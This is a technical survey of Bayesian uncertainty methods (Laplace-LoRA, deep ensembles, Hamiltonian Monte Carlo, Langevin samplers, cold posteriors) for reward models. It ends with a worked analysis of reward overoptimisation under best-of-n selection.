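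A diagonal Laplace approximation keeps one curvature value per weight and ignores all correlations. In the earlier example of two reward weights with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, it gives each weight a variance of 0.19, the same as the mean-field fit, so switching to it from mean-field variational inference would not help with the errors that come from assuming independence. Keeping the correlations can help. Immer and colleagues cite an experiment by Foong and others in which linearised Laplace gave better uncertainty estimates between groups of data than mean-field inference.

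Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation only to LoRA weights. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, a rank-8 adapter has about 6 million. The full curvature matrix for the adapter would still take up about 72 terabytes, so they used KFAC, treating the thin matrices A and B as two separate layers. KFAC gives each layer two factors, one 8 by 8 and the other 4,096 by 4,096, which is as large as the frozen weight matrix, so they stored a low-rank version of the larger factor. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged, and the same group later applied it to reward models.

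Laplace-LoRA reduced calibration error on a small set of commonsense questions to 2.1%, from 31.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, at almost identical accuracy. An ensemble of three adapters reduced it only to 24.7%. The improvements were inconsistent when Yang and colleagues used diagonal curvature instead of KFAC.

However, temperature scaling, a much simpler method, achieves most of this gain. It divides the model's outputs by a single number, chosen on held-out data, to make its probabilities less extreme. When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data and tuned both methods on it, calibration error on the same questions was 12.8% with temperature scaling and 7.8% with Laplace-LoRA. Laplace-LoRA was better calibrated on five of six datasets, but its advantage in log-likelihood was small.

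A single temperature rescales confidence the same way for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so testing on new subjects is more relevant for a reward model. Yang and colleagues trained a model on elementary science questions and tested it on law, where accuracy was about 37%. Calibration error was 35.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 32.7% with the ensemble and 24.7% with Laplace-LoRA, which still left the model badly overconfident.

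Fitting the curvature added 1–5% to the memory used in training and should add about 1% to the time. Prediction takes much more memory. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* tested models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and found that Laplace-LoRA's memory use during prediction grew far faster with model size than any other method's. In the benchmark's active learning test, which started with ten labelled examples and added ten at a time, Laplace-LoRA was the only Bayesian method that did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning in log-likelihood. The researchers suspect that so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature. This is a problem for preference learning, where uncertainty matters most when there are few comparisons.

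A Laplace approximation describes the posterior only near one peak, even when its curvature matrix is exact. Suppose the posterior for a score gap has two equally probable peaks, at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the whole posterior is about 2. A Laplace approximation at either peak gives 0.1, because the second derivatives there contain no information about the other peak.

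### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the procedure as training several networks with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions.

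For example, three reward models might give score gaps (A's score minus B's) of 2, 1.5 and −0.5. Their predicted probabilities that a person picks A are 0.88, 0.82 and 0.38, which average 0.69. The standard deviation of the gaps, 1.3, is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble of K members needs K training runs, K sets of weights and K forward passes per prediction. Training the members in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the total computation. LoRA makes ensembles much more practical because the members share the frozen weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* trains ten adapters, and a typical run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

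Each member of an ensemble starts from different weights, so the ensemble can reach several peaks of the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg consider deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty and attribute their quality to this diversity. The advantage seems smaller with adapters. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, variational methods often outperformed the ten-adapter ensemble with less training time, though the ensemble did well in active learning.

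### Are ensembles Bayesian?

The original deep ensembles paper presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) argues that they are an approximate Bayesian method that replaces the posterior with an average of point masses at several of its peaks. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, write this as variational inference with a mixture of K Gaussians, one around each ensemble member. An ordinary ensemble is the limit as the Gaussians' widths go to zero.

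In that limit, the KL penalty is lower than for a single network by log K, or 1.6 for five members. But the penalty grows as the Gaussians narrow. With a prior of width 1 and Gaussians of width 10⁻⁷, it is about 16 per weight, or over 90 million for a LoRA adapter with 6 million weights. An ensemble therefore fits the formula, but maximising the ELBO would strongly favour wider Gaussians.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further and argue that ensembles are exactly Bayesian if the prior may be learned from the data. Their argument has three steps:

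1. If every setting allowed by the prior fits the data equally well, Bayes' rule multiplies all the probabilities by the same number, so the posterior equals the prior.
2. The evidence is the average likelihood under the prior. The prior that maximises it therefore puts all its probability on the best-fitting settings.
3. Those settings all fit equally well, so by step 1 the posterior equals this prior. If the ensemble's members are all best-fitting settings, an equal mixture of them is one such prior, and averaging their predictions is exact Bayesian averaging.

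The proof is sound, but it gives little support to ensembles in particular. Any distribution over the best-fitting settings satisfies its conditions, including one that puts all its probability on a single network. In the example with three candidate networks, this procedure would put the whole prior on the network that predicts the recorded choice with probability 0.73, and would report no uncertainty after one vote. The result also assumes that a best fit exists. When votes are unanimous under the Bradley–Terry model, this requires some limit on the weights.

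*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) places all these methods in one framework. Each looks for a distribution over weights that has a low average loss and stays close to a reference distribution. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and closeness is measured by KL divergence, the solution is the Bayesian posterior. Without the closeness requirement, any mixture of networks that minimize the loss is a solution, so the objective doesn't determine how much probability each network should have. In practice, ensembles differ from the posterior mainly in these probabilities. An ensemble of K networks gives each one probability 1/K, and how often training ends at a given peak need not match that peak's posterior probability.

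### What a handful of networks can miss

Members of an ensemble differ only through the randomness of training, so their spread can be zero even when data are scarce. The earlier model with one weight for detail and one for politeness is linear, and with a penalty on large weights its loss has a single minimum. Every member converges to that minimum, so the ensemble's spread is zero, whereas the exact standard deviation for an answer that is both more detailed and more polite was 1.95.

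Ensemble members can agree too much, even though large networks have many minima. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that process graphs, such as road maps with traffic sensors. Independently trained members converged to very similar functions. When the test data differed from the training data and errors grew, the ensemble improved the log-likelihood by less than 3%. The researchers call this epistemic collapse, and note that earlier reports of it in classification mainly concerned highly overparameterised models or very large ensembles. Reward models built on language models are also highly overparameterised, and the members of a LoRA ensemble share any mistakes in the frozen weights.

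*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, adds that small ensembles give unstable estimates of the variance. With five draws from a Gaussian, the sample standard deviation falls between about 0.35 and 1.7 times the true one 95% of the time. A system that subtracts this estimate from a reward would apply very different penalties to equally uncertain answers. A five-member ensemble can also miss a rare solution. If one training run in ten ends at that solution, there is a 59% chance that none of the five does.

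### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats a weight setting as the position of a ball on a landscape, where the height U(w) is the negative log of likelihood times prior. Low ground is probable. One round goes as follows:

1. Give the ball a random momentum, drawn from a Gaussian for each weight.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps. Each step uses the gradient of U over the whole dataset to change the momentum, then moves the ball.
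3. Compare the total energy, height plus kinetic energy, at the start and the end. Exact motion would conserve it, so any change is a numerical error.
4. Accept the new position if the energy fell. If it rose by ΔE, accept with probability exp(−ΔE), and otherwise stay at the old position.

In the one-weight example, the ball starts at w = 0 with a momentum of 1. A single step of size 0.5 moves it to 0.56 and lowers the energy by 0.006, so the method accepts the move. A single step of size 2 moves it to 3 and raises the energy by 4.4, so the method accepts the move only about 1% of the time. This accept-or-reject rule (the Metropolis–Hastings rule) makes the method exact in the long run because it corrects for the error of simulating in finite steps.

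The rule also makes the method slow in large networks. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) explain in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* that the energy error grows with the number of weights, so the steps have to shrink to keep the acceptance rate steady. The ball then covers less distance per step, and every step still needs a gradient over all the data. A common variant, the No-U-Turn Sampler, chooses the length of each simulation automatically and can use up to 1,024 gradients for one sample. The main practical error is that a chain short enough to run explores too little, especially when several isolated peaks matter.

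### Sampling with part of the data

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, looks almost the same as ordinary training. It estimates the gradient of U from a batch of the data and adds random noise to each step:

w ← w − η ∇U(w) + √(2η) ε.

Here η is the step size and ε is a fresh Gaussian draw for each weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards the peak, while the noise keeps them from settling there. With very small steps and exact gradients, the weights visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

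SGLD normally has no accept-or-reject step, so the error from finite steps remains. For a Gaussian posterior with variance 1 and exact gradients, a step size of η gives samples with variance 1/(1 − η/2), which is 1.05 for η = 0.1 and 1.33 for η = 0.5. Shrinking the step size towards zero during the run removes this bias in the limit, but Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that practitioners often keep the step size fixed.

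The second bias comes from using batches, which add more noise to the gradient than the formula calls for and so spread the samples out further. If the gradient noise has variance v, the variance of the samples becomes (1 + ηv/2)/(1 − η/2). With 50,000 comparisons in batches of 100, v is about 500 in this example if the model describes people's choices well. A step size of 0.1 then gives a variance of 27 instead of 1. The step size has to be below 0.0004 to keep the excess variance below about 10%.

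Some variants scale the steps separately for each weight, as Adam does in ordinary training. Rajpal and colleagues point out that this adds another bias unless the method includes a correction term, which takes a lot of computation and which most practical versions leave out. Their method avoids the correction by adjusting a single step size shared by all the weights. On handwritten digits, their method made no difference with a Gaussian prior and helped slightly with a prior that favours many near-zero weights.

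### Microcanonical Langevin ensembles

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues combine an ensemble with a faster sampler. In microcanonical Langevin sampling, the ball always moves at the same speed. The gradient changes only its direction, and a little random noise turns it further so that it reaches new regions. Their method, MILE, has three stages:

1. Train K networks from different random starts, as for a deep ensemble.
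2. Start a chain at each network and run 50,000 warm-up steps, which also set the step size and how long the ball keeps its direction.
3. Run another 10,000 steps and keep every tenth or every hundredth weight setting.

MILE leaves out the accept-or-reject step. Sommer and colleagues argue that a slightly smaller step size makes the resulting error negligible compared with the errors from a bad starting point and from having few samples. MILE controls this error by monitoring how much the energy varies from step to step.

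On six small regression datasets, MILE had a better held-out log-likelihood than both the plain ensemble and an ensemble of No-U-Turn chains. On a protein dataset, training the ensemble took 12 minutes, and sampling added 20 minutes with MILE and 153 with the No-U-Turn Sampler. MILE's gain over a plain ensemble was smaller on larger networks. Accuracy on pictures of clothes rose from 86.3% to 88.5% for an image classifier with 7,452 weights, and from 91.8% to 92.5% for one with 61,706. For the largest network, a film review classifier with 106,190 weights, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 78.8%.

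Each of the 60,000 steps requires two gradients over the whole dataset. With 50,000 comparisons, a single chain would need 6 billion comparison gradients, which is far too many for a reward model built on a large language model.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, therefore adapted the method to batches by letting the gradient noise from the batches replace the random noise that the sampler normally adds. They prove that this works in the limit of small steps if the noise is equally strong in all directions, which real gradient noise is not. In a ten-dimensional test with a known answer, they measured the squared error in the average of the squared weights, relative to the variance of the squared weights. The error was 0.0001 with exact gradients. With unequal noise, it was 0.18 for SGLD and 0.25 for the simplest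 batch version of their own sampler. Dividing each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its noise reduced the error to 0.04, still hundreds of times the error with exact gradients.

Large networks also made the sampler unstable, and a run could end up in regions of extremely low likelihood. Sommer and colleagues added a check that undoes any step whose energy error is above roughly the 98th percentile of recent errors. This check replaces the accept-or-reject rule and takes little computation, but it doesn't correct for the many smaller errors, and the team acknowledges that some bias remains.

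On CIFAR-10 with an 11.2-million-weight network, the plain ensemble reached 90.0% accuracy and the new sampler reached 91.4%. Cyclical SGLD, whose step size rises and falls in cycles, did as well as the new sampler. On a 22-million-weight image network, the new sampler reached 77.3%, against 76.9% for the ensemble and 76.4% for cyclical SGLD. Its clearest advantage was on a small language model with 10.8 million weights, where it improved on the starting networks at every step size tested across four orders of magnitude. A standard stochastic-gradient version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo failed badly when the step size was wrong.

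### Storage, training runs and errors

The table lists the forms of these methods that best suit large networks, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. K is the number of ensemble members or chains.

| Method | What it stores | Training runs | Can it cover several peaks? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | A mean and a width for each weight | One | No | Ignores correlations, so it is too confident about some comparisons and not confident enough about others |
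| Laplace approximation with KFAC | The trained weights and two small matrices per layer | One, plus a pass to estimate the curvature | No | Describes only the surroundings of one solution, with a symmetric Gaussian |
| Deep ensemble | K sets of weights | K | Yes, up to K | Members may agree where they should differ, and a few of them give a noisy estimate |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Every weight setting it keeps | None required, but up to tens of thousands of passes through the data per sample | Only with several chains, in practice | Chains of affordable length may explore too little |
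| SGLD | Every weight setting it keeps | One long run | Rarely, within a single run | Finite steps and batch noise spread the samples too widely |
| Microcanonical Langevin ensemble | Typically 100 to 1,000 weight settings per chain | K, plus a sampling run from each | Yes, up to about K | No exact accept-or-reject step, and extra bias when it uses batches |

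## How close do the approximations come to the true posterior, and does closeness help?

Measuring how far an approximation lies from the posterior requires a reference close to the posterior. For a modern network, that reference is the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) run that Izmailov and colleagues published in 2021. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still call it the gold standard, and Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, describe it as the largest experiment of its kind.

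### The reference run

Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior of a 20-layer image network with roughly 270,000 weights, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and every step required a full pass through those images. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which took over 60 million passes in total.

The run used 512 TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. Each sample took about an hour, so 290 samples take about 12 days, even with the three chains running in parallel. Izmailov and colleagues call HMC impractical for most real uses and present the run only as a measurement tool.

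The chains seemed to agree on predictions but not on every weight, and Jordahn and colleagues note that other researchers have since questioned whether the chains explore the whole posterior. The run also covers only one kind of task and uses a network about 26,000 times smaller than a 7-billion-weight reward model.

### Distance from the reference

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures to compare each method's predictions with those of HMC. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods give the same label the highest probability. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two methods' label probabilities, averaged over the test images. For a preference comparison, which has only two possible outcomes, it is the difference between the probabilities the two methods give the same outcome, so predictions of 0.73 and 0.60 are 0.13 apart.

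| Method | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation distance | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 85.48 | 0.190 | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.75 | 0.136 | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.52 | 0.115 | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| SGLD | 91.54 | 0.110 | 89.3 | 78.8 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.67 | 0.099 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
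| One HMC chain, against the other two | 94.01 | 0.074 | 89.6 | 70.9 |

The last row shows how much two samples of the same posterior differ, so we can't expect any method to do much better. Mean-field variational inference is almost twice as far away, even though Izmailov and colleagues started it from a trained network and averaged 50 draws. Ensembles come closer. The best sampler was a stochastic-gradient version of HMC with a step size that rises and falls in cycles.

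Mean-field inference probably does badly here because its approximating family is too simple, and a richer family can do much better. Balabanov and colleagues reused the published chains to test an ensemble of 50 networks trained with dropout, which they derive as a form of variational inference. The ensemble agreed with HMC on 94.1% of the test images, at a distance of 0.080, compared with 92.5% and 0.100 for their own plain ensemble. However, they tuned the dropout rates to match the HMC results. A developer with a new problem has no HMC run to tune against, so these figures show what the family can represent rather than what a developer would normally get.

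On ordinary photographs, methods closer to HMC tended to be more accurate, but the relationship is loose. One of the samplers was slightly closer to HMC than the ensemble but a percentage point less accurate. The methods ranked differently on calibration. Balabanov and colleagues report a higher expected calibration error for the HMC chains (0.059) than for a plain ensemble (0.028), because HMC gave too little confidence to predictions that were mostly correct.

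### Corrupted photographs

The last column of the table gives accuracy on test photographs altered in 16 ways, such as by adding noise, at five levels of severity. HMC scored 70.9%, about the same as a single ordinary network, while the ensemble scored 77.0%. The two stochastic-gradient samplers with the most elaborate step rules were closer to HMC on these images than plain SGLD was, and less accurate than SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that doing well on corrupted data may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

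HMC's probabilities on the corrupted images were also worse. They may be a better test than accuracy, since a good posterior should arguably be unsure about damaged photographs. In the figures from Balabanov and colleagues, HMC's average negative log-likelihood was 0.88, compared with 0.65 for a plain ensemble, and its calibration error was 0.079, compared with 0.042.

Izmailov and colleagues tested small networks on handwritten digits after adding strong noise to the test images. An ordinary network classified nearly 60% of the noisy images correctly, while a single HMC sample classified only about 20% correctly. A typical draw from the posterior fits the training data less well than a network trained to a minimum of the loss. Averaging hundreds of draws more than makes up for this on clean images, but not on noisy ones.

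The standard priors also seem to cause such failures, according to a follow-up study by Izmailov and others that Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) cite in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, its weight never affects a training prediction, so the posterior leaves that weight as spread out as the prior did. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks it to zero. If noise then makes the pixel nonzero, each draw from the posterior adds a different random amount to the output, while the ordinary network's output does not change.

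A reward model can have the same problem. In the earlier example with weights for detail and politeness, scores drawn from the exact posterior vary widely for an answer that is better on both. That spread is useful if the system subtracts a penalty for it, but a single draw is a poor guide to which answer is better. On unfamiliar answers, a more exact posterior is therefore only as good as its prior.

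### The cold-posterior dispute

A year before the HMC run, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the exact posterior was worth approximating. They sampled from the posteriors of two networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one that classifies film reviews, and found that the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Its predictions improved when they cooled the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. On CIFAR-10, the gains were large for T below 0.1 and persisted down to 0.0001.

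Cooling the posterior to T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every observation ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten. In the one-weight example, with one vote for A, the posterior still peaks at a score gap of 0.40, but its width there falls from 0.90 to 0.28. As T approaches zero, only the peaks remain, and samples from the posterior come to resemble a deep ensemble.

Wenzel and colleagues also found that the practice was widespread. They list four papers on sampling that used temperatures between 1/5 and less than 1/1,000, in two cases unintentionally because of their code. Many variational methods reduce the KL penalty, which has much the same effect, and the papers Wenzel and colleagues list multiply it by numbers between 1/2 and 1/100,000. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

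They considered errors in the sampler, the prior and the likelihood as possible causes. Two new diagnostics suggested that their sampler was accurate. It also matched HMC on small networks with artificial data drawn from the model itself, where T = 1 was best. They therefore suspected the model more than the inference, and questioned whether more accurate approximations would be useful if the posterior itself was poor.

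Izmailov and colleagues concluded instead that the effect was largely an artefact of data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the photographs. When they ran HMC on the film reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than any other temperature they tried, and beat both an ordinary network and an ensemble. They then reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with Wenzel and colleagues' code. Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation, but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without.

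This answers the question about the posterior better than the practical one. The best of the four results, 91.1%, still came from augmentation with a cold posterior, and developers who train image networks want to use augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues could not use augmentation in their HMC runs, because randomly changing the images also changes the loss that the sampler follows.

### What data augmentation does to the likelihood

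Kapoor and colleagues worked out why augmentation should call for a lower temperature. Suppose each photograph has K altered versions, and the sampler sees one at random whenever the photograph comes up. On average, each version then contributes 1/K of the gradient it would contribute as a separate observation. The sampler settles on

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) Πᵢ Πⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), w)^(1/K),

where tⱼ(xᵢ) is version j of photograph i and yᵢ is its label. With ten versions, the network has to fit ten times as many images, but the labels carry no more weight than before. It therefore underfits. Setting T to 1/K on the likelihood would restore full weight to every version.

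Kapoor and colleagues point out that full weight may be too much. If all ten versions were identical, they would contain no more information than one, and counting them as ten observations would make the network overconfident. The right count lies between 1 and K. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, 2022) proves in simplified settings that the temperature acts as this effective sample size. It also finds that the best temperature depends on how far the network's design already makes it ignore such alterations.

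Kapoor and colleagues add that the usual likelihood assumes too much noise in the labels. If all sets of probabilities over 100 labels are equally plausible beforehand, then after seeing one label, the expected probability of that label on the same image is 2/101, about 2%. With T = 0.01, it is 50.5%, which is closer to what people believe about photographs with carefully checked labels. When they built this belief directly into the likelihood, the cold-posterior effect disappeared even with augmentation.

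*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) shows that this fix relied on an approximation that changed the likelihood as well as the prior. The paper instead uses a prior that favours confident predictions on the training data and leaves the likelihood unchanged. This raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with augmentation from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as high as with a cold posterior. But at the stronger settings, sampling from a random start did no better than guessing, so the researchers had to start from a network that already fitted all the training data. They concede that cold posteriors are much easier to sample and remain the practical choice.

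The case for cooling is weaker for preference data. Under a uniform prior on the probability that a person prefers A, a single vote for A raises the expected probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Cooling to T = 0.1 raises it to 11/12, as ten votes for A would without cooling. This does little harm on CIFAR-10, where almost everyone agrees on the label of an image. But when people split six to four between two chatbot answers, cooling counts one person's preference as strong evidence that nearly everyone shares it.

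Marek and colleagues describe Laurence Aitchison's argument that image datasets call for cold posteriors because their curators kept only images that several labellers agreed on. The probability that H independent labellers all choose a label is the single-labeller probability raised to the power H. By the same reasoning, if developers keep only pairs on which three people made the same choice, tempering the likelihood with T = 1/3 is correct for those pairs.

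### What augmentation leaves unexplained

The cold-posterior effect has causes other than data augmentation. Marek and colleagues report that one group still found the effect after giving augmentation a proper likelihood. Another group found that the effect grew as the dataset shrank, which suggests that the Gaussian prior is wrong in a way that large datasets hide. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect in a reinforcement learning agent that learns the long-run value of its actions. Across five temperatures on a set of simple video games, colder posteriors were clearly associated with higher scores. These findings matter for preference learning because it has few human answers compared with the number of weights.

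Cooling can also help by offsetting errors in the inference, because it narrows the samples that stochastic-gradient methods spread too widely. Izmailov and colleagues point out that Wenzel and colleagues themselves got good results at T = 1 on the film reviews with large batches, which add less noise.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the effect appears only if the ordinary posterior underfits the data, and that a cold posterior is itself an ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood. Choosing T therefore amounts to choosing a model. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) made a looser version of this point earlier, arguing that every model is wrong somehow and that tempering is an honest way to allow for it. I find no conflict between this and the augmentation result.

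Researchers still disagree about how much of the benefit of cooling remains unexplained. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) argues that cooling corrects more than a wrong noise level, and finds that the coldest limit, a single deterministic network, is nearly always best. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) says nobody has completely explained the effect, and *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats it as a reason to question both priors and inference methods. Sommer and Rügamer list it among the misconceptions that hold sampling back. The evidence supports them on image networks without augmentation, but not yet on small datasets or in reinforcement learning.

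### Local posteriors inside an ensemble

Adding local uncertainty around each member of an ensemble should bring the approximation closer to the posterior, and Jordahn and colleagues tested whether it also improves predictions. They used two datasets of photographs, one of film-review sentences and one of molecules whose energy the network had to predict. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they trained 30 networks and drew ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 from them.

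They then gave every member its own local distribution using SWAG, a Laplace approximation on the last layer only, or that approximation reshaped by an additional trained transformation so that it need not be Gaussian. The main measure was the average log-probability of the correct answer on test data.

For a single network, the local distributions nearly always helped. With two members, some of the combined methods were no better than a plain ensemble of the same size. With 20 members, the plain ensemble beat almost all of them, and the only exceptions were a few that did marginally better on the molecules. IVON and Monte Carlo dropout showed much the same pattern, except for dropout on the film reviews and the molecules.

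This result is less discouraging for reward models, because few developers can afford to run 20 of them on every answer, and with five members SWAG still ranked slightly ahead of the plain ensemble on average. The local distributions also did slightly better on data unlike the training set, though often slightly worse on familiar data. That trade-off might be reasonable for a reward model that is being optimised against. But the gains were small, and with five or more members the last-layer methods ranked behind the plain ensemble.

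### Sampling or optimisation

Sommer and Rügamer argue that researchers should stop refining optimised approximations and put their effort into sampling, because better optimisation cannot recover what a fixed approximating family leaves out. In their small regression example, one chain of 1,000 samples predicted about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time to run.

Several papers report results for larger networks. On an image network with 73 million weights, sampling gave an average negative log-likelihood of 0.31 and a calibration error of 0.005, compared with 0.56 and 0.014 for averaging the weights visited late in training. The most relevant result for reward models comes from the language model Llama 3. Sampling 218 million of its weights raised a score for recognising unfamiliar inputs from 0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The loss on English text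 got slightly worse, from 4.20 to 4.40.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against variational inference than against ordinary training, because the baselines are ensembles, averaged weights and single networks, although Sommer and Rügamer add that the method in one of the underlying studies also beat variational inference and the Laplace approximation. None of the results covers accuracy on altered inputs, where the most faithful sampler did badly. The chains Sommer and Rügamer recommend may avoid that problem, because they start from trained networks and stay close to them. If so, they are useful partly because they do not sample the whole posterior.

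The case for variational methods rests mainly on scale and convenience. Shen and colleagues, for example, used IVON to train a 773-million-weight language model. Sommer and Rügamer agree that optimised methods are closer to how people already train networks, and concede that samplers working on batches are very sensitive to the batch size, step size and noise level. But IVON has sensitive settings too. Mean-field inference did poorly against HMC in 2021, before IVON, so that result is weak evidence of how IVON's predictions would compare.

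For adapters, much of the practical difference between sampling and variational inference disappears. A LoRA adapter with 6 million weights takes 24 megabytes, so 1,000 samples of it take 24 gigabytes, slightly less than the 7-billion-weight model they modify. Scoring an answer with ten of those samples takes as many passes as scoring it with ten variational draws. Sommer and Rügamer object to discarding the other 990 because they may contain useful information, and propose compressing all the samples into a small, well-chosen set. They describe this as the next research direction, so developers can't yet rely on it.

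They are also cautious about what any of these methods would add to a language model that writes freely, where many continuations are acceptable and the benefit of measuring epistemic uncertainty is unclear. They see a much better case for using them when the model acts as a classifier, as a reward model does when it predicts which of two answers a person will pick.

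## What does approximation error do to a learned reward?

A reward model that predicts people's choices well on average can still be a bad target for optimisation. A system that searches for high scores ends up with the few top-scoring answers, and inflated scores are much more common among these than among ordinary answers. Developers can use uncertainty estimates to decide which of those scores to distrust, so an error in the estimates can change which answer is selected.

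### Choosing the best of 100 answers

Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a prompt, and their true rewards follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Ninety of the answers resemble the reward model's training data, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The other ten are unfamiliar, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 3. The errors average zero for both kinds, so the reward model has no bias for or against unfamiliar answers.

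The unfamiliar scores have a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, compared with 1.09 for the familiar ones. On average, the highest of the ten unfamiliar scores is about 4.9 and the highest of the 90 familiar scores is about 2.6. An unfamiliar answer therefore gets the highest score about nine times out of ten.

A high score is partly merit and partly luck. If both are Gaussian, the expected true reward of an answer is its score multiplied by

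variance of true rewards / (variance of true rewards + variance of errors).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The factor is 0.92 for familiar answers and 0.1 for unfamiliar ones. The last column of the table shows the results if a developer believes the error on unfamiliar answers has a standard deviation of 1, which makes the factor 0.5.

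| Answers | Highest raw score | Its expected true reward | Estimate if the unfamiliar error is understated as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 familiar | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 unfamiliar | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Best-of-100 on the raw scores usually returns an answer worth about 0.5. With the correct shrinkage, the best familiar answer easily scores highest and is worth 2.4. With the understated error, the choice is close to a coin toss, and the chosen answer is worth about 1.6 on average. Understating the error by a factor of three is quite realistic. In the earlier example with weights for detail and politeness, the mean-field fit gave a standard deviation of 0.62 for the unfamiliar kind of comparison, while the exact value was 1.95.

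Overstating the error on the unfamiliar answers would do no harm here, because the familiar answer would still be chosen. It would do harm in a task where the best answers tend to be unusual. Getting the overall size of the uncertainty wrong matters less, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change their order. For the same reason, rescaling the scores with a single temperature can't correct a wrong choice.

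If the score were an average over the exact posterior, and the prior were right, it would already include the shrinkage, and developers could pick the answer with the highest score. They need corrections because the score usually comes from one trained network, or from an approximation to the posterior that is too confident about the answers that matter.

Drawing more answers can make the result worse. Suppose each answer has a one in ten chance of being unfamiliar. The expected true reward of the top-scoring answer rises to about 1.2 at best-of-20, then falls to about 0.8 at best-of-100. Two levels of noise are enough to cause this reward overoptimisation.

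### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

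They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly errors reduce the gain. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when n is about 147 and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it at n = 60,000.

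Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning changed the language model much more than best-of-n did for the same gain.

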